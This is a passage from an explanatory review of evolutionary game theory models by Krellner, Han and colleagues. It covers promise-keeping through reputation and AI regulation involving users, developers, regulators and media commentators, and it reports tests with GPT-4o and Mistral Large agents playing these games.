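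In the main simulations, 100 people started as defectors and occasionally tried a new strategy at random. With a 1% error rate, more than 70% of actions were cooperative in almost all conditions where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and promising. Without errors, the figure was close to 90%. Observant upholders were the most common type at a benefit of 5.5, but they coexisted with cooperators who were more trusting and a few fakers. At a benefit of 1.5, too low to cover both costs, cooperation died out.

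Very large benefits also reduced cooperation somewhat, because they encouraged naive promises, which in turn encouraged fakers. Making promises more expensive counteracted this. Krellner and Han suggest that an extravagant wedding might be useful for the same reason, although people in their model could not choose how much to spend.

Han's earlier models of commitment required someone to enforce the agreed compensation when a promise was broken. The main advance here is that reputation is enough. But the system depends on everyone knowing, without error, who has made a promise to whom. Krellner and Han acknowledge that cooperation might suffer if people missed some interactions or were mistaken about whether a promise existed. Someone whom nobody trusts also has little chance to redeem themselves, because they can make a new promise only to a naive partner. The main results held under several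 assumptions about how often this happens.

Another limit is that all nine strategies judge others by the same moral rule. They differ in when to promise and cooperate, but not in what they treat as deserving a good reputation. The simulations show that keeping promises can spread where people already condemn those who break them, but not that this way of judging would prevail over others. Perret and colleagues had studied that kind of question with their 258 strategies.

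Krellner and Han published the final version in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, online in May 2025 and in an issue dated December 2025. Their solution does not directly apply to the donation game, where the recipient has nothing to offer in return. It can work if two people promise to support each other before they know which of them will need help, as friends and spouses often do. Krellner and Han also give the example of a defensive alliance between states, which usually have no higher authority to enforce their promises.

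## Models of AI regulation, user trust and the media

Krellner's papers on AI regulation have many authors, 11 for *Trust AI Regulation?* and 18 for *Media and responsible AI governance*. Both papers list them alphabetically, with Han as corresponding author, so Krellner's position in the list does not show what he contributed. The findings are collective and do not show his own views on how governments should regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute funded the workshops on modelling AI governance that led to both papers.

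Alalawi and colleagues published the journal version of the earlier paper in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, online in July 2025 and in an issue dated January 2026. Balabanova and colleagues published theirs in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026. Both preprints contain small errors in signs and stability conditions, so their formulas are worth checking against the journal versions before reuse. Krellner is also listed as an author of three follow-up papers. The two most recent give his affiliation as the University of Stirling in 2025 and the University of Technology Dresden in March 2026.

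### Why regulators stop enforcing

Alalawi and colleagues model populations of users, developers and regulators. Each game has one player from each population. The user either adopts the developer's AI system or does not. The developer builds the system safely, at an extra cost, or unsafely. The regulator either enforces the safety rules, also at a cost, or is lenient. Players imitate only members of their own population.

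In the main example, a safe system is worth 4 to the user. The value of an unsafe one is 4 multiplied by a factor that can be negative, so the user gains 0.8 if the factor is 0.2 and loses 0.4 if it is −0.1. The developer earns 4 from each sale. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and the fine is 1.5 if a regulator catches an unsafe system. The regulator receives 4 whenever a user adopts the system, for instance from a tax on sales. It spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 on punishing an offender.

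The table shows what developers and regulators earn if users adopt every system, and what regulators earn under two possible remedies.

| Developer | Regulator | Developer earns | Regulator earns | Regulator earns with a reward of 2 per offender | Regulator earns if users avoid lenient regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lenient | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
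| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lenient | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without a remedy, a lenient regulator receives a payoff of 4 whatever the developer does, and an enforcing one always receives less. Enforcement disappears, and developers then have no reason to build safely. Users keep adopting AI if unsafe AI is still worth something to them, and otherwise stop. A heavier fine makes no difference because no regulators are left to impose it.

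The first remedy is for the government to reward regulators who catch unsafe developers. A reward of 2 leaves the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishment. If a share z of regulators enforce, an unsafe developer expects 4 − 1.5z and a safe one gets 3.5, so developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. If a share d of developers are unsafe, an enforcing regulator expects 3.5 + 1.5d and a lenient one gets 4, so regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe.

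The result is a cycle. When unsafe developers are common, regulators start to enforce, and once enough regulators enforce, developers switch to safety. Regulators then find few offenders and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The preprint lists a state with universal adoption, safe developers and lenient regulators as stable under some conditions, but this must be a mistake, since a developer in that state can save 0.5 by developing unsafely.

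If all users keep adopting, the equations imply that, averaged over a full cycle, one third of developers are unsafe and one third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine would leave the average share of unsafe developers unchanged and halve the average share of regulators who enforce, because half as much enforcement would be enough to deter developers. Raising the regulators' net reward from 1.5 to 5 would reduce the average share of unsafe developers to 10%. But rewards of this kind cannot end unsafe development altogether, because regulators who depend on catching offenders always need some offenders.

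The cycle also depends on users continuing to use AI as its safety rises and falls. In simulations with 100 members in each population, they did so only if unsafe AI still benefited them somewhat. If it harmed them, AI never became widely used.

### Users who check the regulator

The second remedy is conditional trust, where users learn whether a regulator has a good reputation and adopt AI only if it does. A lenient regulator then loses the income from adoption, as the last column of the table shows.

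This makes full cooperation stable without any reward from the government. When everyone cooperates, a user who refused to adopt would give up 4. A developer who cut corners would save 0.5 but pay a fine of 1.5. A regulator who stopped enforcing would save 0.5 but lose 4. For cooperation to be stable, the fine must therefore exceed the cost of safety, and the regulator's income from adoption must exceed the cost of enforcement. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing and does better to be lenient. Conditional users then adopt nothing. If unsafe AI would have been worth 0.8 to them, they end up worse off than if they had adopted unconditionally.

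Conditional trust can also emerge when nobody adopts AI. As long as all regulators are lenient, conditional users get the same payoff as people who always refuse, so their numbers can grow by chance. At the lower cost, regulators do better by enforcing once more than one user in seven is conditional, even if every developer is still unsafe. In the simulations, conditional trust led to safe development and adoption at this cost, whatever the reward for catching offenders and whether unsafe AI was mildly useful or harmful.

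Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible, because evaluating the most advanced AI systems takes expensive computing and scarce experts whom developers also want to hire. They advise governments to build their own capacity to assess AI and to subsidise promising evaluators.

The remedy relies on every user knowing each regulator's record, at no cost and without error. Krellner's own research sets aside this assumption, known as public assessment. Alalawi and colleagues propose ways to make such records easier to obtain. Governments could register AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system, and regulators could announce their tests in advance. Academics and commentators could explain which regulators are reliable. These proposals are sensible, but the model does not show how much error or disagreement conditional trust could withstand.

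It also matters that the regulator's income depends on adoption. Users can put pressure on a private auditor because it loses business when they stay away, whereas a public agency with a fixed budget would lose no income. Alalawi and colleagues partly have private auditors in mind.

Another weakness resembles one in the models of reputation. Users in this version either trust conditionally or never adopt, so nobody adopts without checking. But once all regulators enforce, a user who adopted without checking would do as well as one who checked, and better if checking takes any effort. Unchecked adoption could then spread, as unconditional help can spread among people who follow Simple Standing, until regulators can get away with being lenient again.

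### Commentators who investigate

To model where users get their information, Balabanova and colleagues add a fourth population, the commentariat, made up of media and other opinion leaders. A commentator can either pay to investigate, and then always give correct advice, or guess for free. Users either follow the advice or never adopt AI. Commentators gain reputation when users follow correct advice and lose it when users follow wrong advice.

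Suppose that all users follow advice and that guesses are wrong half the time. An investigator earns the full reputational gain minus the cost of investigating. A commentator who guesses earns half the gain minus half the loss. Investigating therefore pays if

(reputational gain + reputational loss) / 2 > cost of investigating

If the gain and the loss are each 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile. If it costs 5, the gain and the loss must add up to more than 10. Both count only when users listen, so if half the users ignore all advice, the benefit of investigating is halved. One passage of the preprint mixes up the chances of a wrong and a correct guess, but this makes no difference when both are one half.

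In one variant, commentators can investigate developers. Users who receive informed advice adopt only safe systems, so a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. If commentators guess, a safe developer expects 1.5 and an unsafe one expects 2, as long as regulators are lenient. Developers therefore earn more by being safe if more than one commentator in eight investigates, even without enforcement. Regulators then have little to do, because users avoid the unsafe developers that regulators would otherwise catch. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. Their preprint omits this outcome from its list of stable states, but the conditions in its table show that it is stable when investigating is worthwhile for commentators.

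In the other variant, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt only if they hear that the regulator enforces. This is conditional trust, except that the information is costly to obtain. Full cooperation is stable if commentators gain from investigating, the regulator's income exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Investigating developers requires less, since it can work even if regulation is too expensive or the fine too small. However, that comparison assumes that a journalist can uncover a developer's safety practices as cheaply and reliably as a regulator's inaction, which is doubtful when the evidence is inside a private company.

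Balabanova and colleagues also simulated the four populations with an investigation cost of 5, which they consider unrealistically high. When commentators had little reputation to gain or lose, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Stronger reputational incentives restored accurate reporting and safety. Users followed the commentators' advice throughout, even when it was unreliable, because unsafe AI still had some value to them in these simulations.

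If unsafe AI harms users, both variants have another stable state, in which nobody investigates, adopts, builds safely or enforces. In that state, a lone investigator would have no audience and a lone safe developer would have no customers. Good incentives can therefore sustain a working system even when they are not enough to create one. The group mainly recommends making developers and regulators more transparent, as well as AI systems, because this would make investigations easier.

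### When users stop checking

Two of the follow-up papers allow users to adopt without checking, and in both, good behaviour can undermine itself. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) removed the regulator in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* Krellner is the last of its 18 authors, who are not listed alphabetically.

Users in this model can always adopt, never adopt, follow a good media outlet or follow a bad one. In the main example, the good outlet is right 90% of the time and costs the user 0.1, while the bad one is free and gives random advice. A safe system gives the user a payoff of 0.4, and an unsafe one gives -0.8. Developers earn 0.4 per sale and pay 0.1 for safety.

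If everyone follows the good outlet, a safe developer earns 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.04, so developers become safe. But users then earn 0.4 by adopting blindly and 0.26 by paying for advice that is sometimes wrong. Blind adoption spreads, unsafe developers exploit it, and the good outlet becomes valuable again.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues calculated the outcomes of more than a million starting mixtures of strategies. In 38.6% of cases, the populations ended with only unsafe developers and users who never adopted. Simulated finite populations could escape from this state because players sometimes tried a strategy at random. So media can sustain safe development without a regulator, but whether they do depends on the starting point and on how often people experiment.

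The group links its model to indirect reciprocity and cites Krellner and Han's article on pleasing. The main difference is that nobody judges the users, so they have no reputation to protect. They reward developers with a good reputation because they want safe products. Two users can still receive conflicting verdicts on the same developer, just as Carl and Dora disagreed about Ben. But outlets judge developers only by whether their products are safe, so one wrong verdict does not distort the next. Users also rely on one outlet at a time. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave biased media and users who hear contradictory reports to future work.

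Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, criticise earlier models, including their own group's, for treating trust as a single decision to adopt. They define trust as checking less often. In their model, users and developers meet repeatedly, for ten rounds in the main example. Some users check every time, while others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row and then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, the second strategy reduces checking by just over half.

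Checking discourages unsafe development because an unsafe developer loses a vigilant user after one round. If a sale is worth 4, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round with a vigilant user and 3.9 with a user who never checks. A safe developer earns 3.5. If all users are willing to adopt, unsafe development is more profitable only when more than about 89% of them have stopped checking altogether.

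How quickly users reach that point depends on the cost of checking. With this weak penalty, Bashir and colleagues found lasting safety when this cost was low and recurring breakdowns when it was 0.5 per round. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers then exploited them, and adoption collapsed. A penalty larger than the cost of safety prevents this, because developers then earn more by developing safely even if nobody checks.

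However, the penalty in this model is a fixed rule. No regulator decides whether to impose it, so the model omits the problem that the 2024 paper began with. Developers are also either always safe or always unsafe, so the model excludes a developer who behaves safely until users trust it and then becomes unsafe, which is what occasional checks would most need to address.

### Rival developers and bystanders

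None of these models contains a real race between developers. In the 2024 model, a sale is worth 4 whether or not a competitor gets to market first. If cutting corners also won a lead worth 1, safety would cost a developer 1.5 in all, and a fine of 1.5 would not make safety more profitable than cutting corners, even if every regulator enforced it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully capture this competition, and say that even fairly safety-minded companies cannot be expected to strike the best balance under this pressure.

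They also acknowledge that each player has very few choices. Real users choose between products, and companies can move to countries with lighter rules. The group proposes modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where developers can move and regulators can copy more successful blocs. They defend the present version by arguing that a simple model helps policymakers see what they must assume for a given system of regulation to work.

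The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user who adopts an unsafe system, and this omission matters more for the most serious risks of AI. Users can discipline developers by not adopting their systems, but people harmed by a system that others use cannot. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention biased decisions against minorities and political polarisation as examples of wider harms that would require a substantially different model.

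### Language models as players

Alalawi and colleagues call for research that tests their predictions on real users, developers and regulators, but neither they nor the later groups had such data. Two of the papers instead report games between large language models, which some researchers have proposed as stand-ins for people. Both used GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The results date from spring 2025, and newer models might play differently.

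In the tests by Balabanova and colleagues, four copies of the same language model took the roles of regulator, developer, user and commentator. Each received the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices and made one decision without communicating with the others. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when the gain in reputation was large enough. When commentators investigated developers, developers were mostly safe and regulators were lenient. When commentators investigated regulators instead, regulators still mostly failed to enforce, contrary to the theory, and developers were less safe. GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large.

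Users nearly always adopted the AI system. The group's explanation is that even unsafe AI benefited them, but in a sample prompt in the preprint, users lose 0.2 when they adopt an unsafe system on uninformed advice. The explanation fails if the other prompts used the same value.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2025), which again has Krellner among its 18 authors, tested the three-player model of 2024 with LLM agents. In single games, conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting and cooperative, even when the cost of regulation was 5 and the theory predicts collapse. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large agents, which refused to adopt as users and defected as developers and regulators, even when the cost of regulation was low. Over ten rounds, cooperation tended to decline among GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators, while among their Mistral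 Large counterparts it fell at first and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust institutions from their training data, or that they respond differently to details of the payoffs. They warn that the choice of model can affect the results as much as the choice of participants does in a human experiment. The tests used only two models, which reacted in opposite ways to the same change, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to conditional trust.
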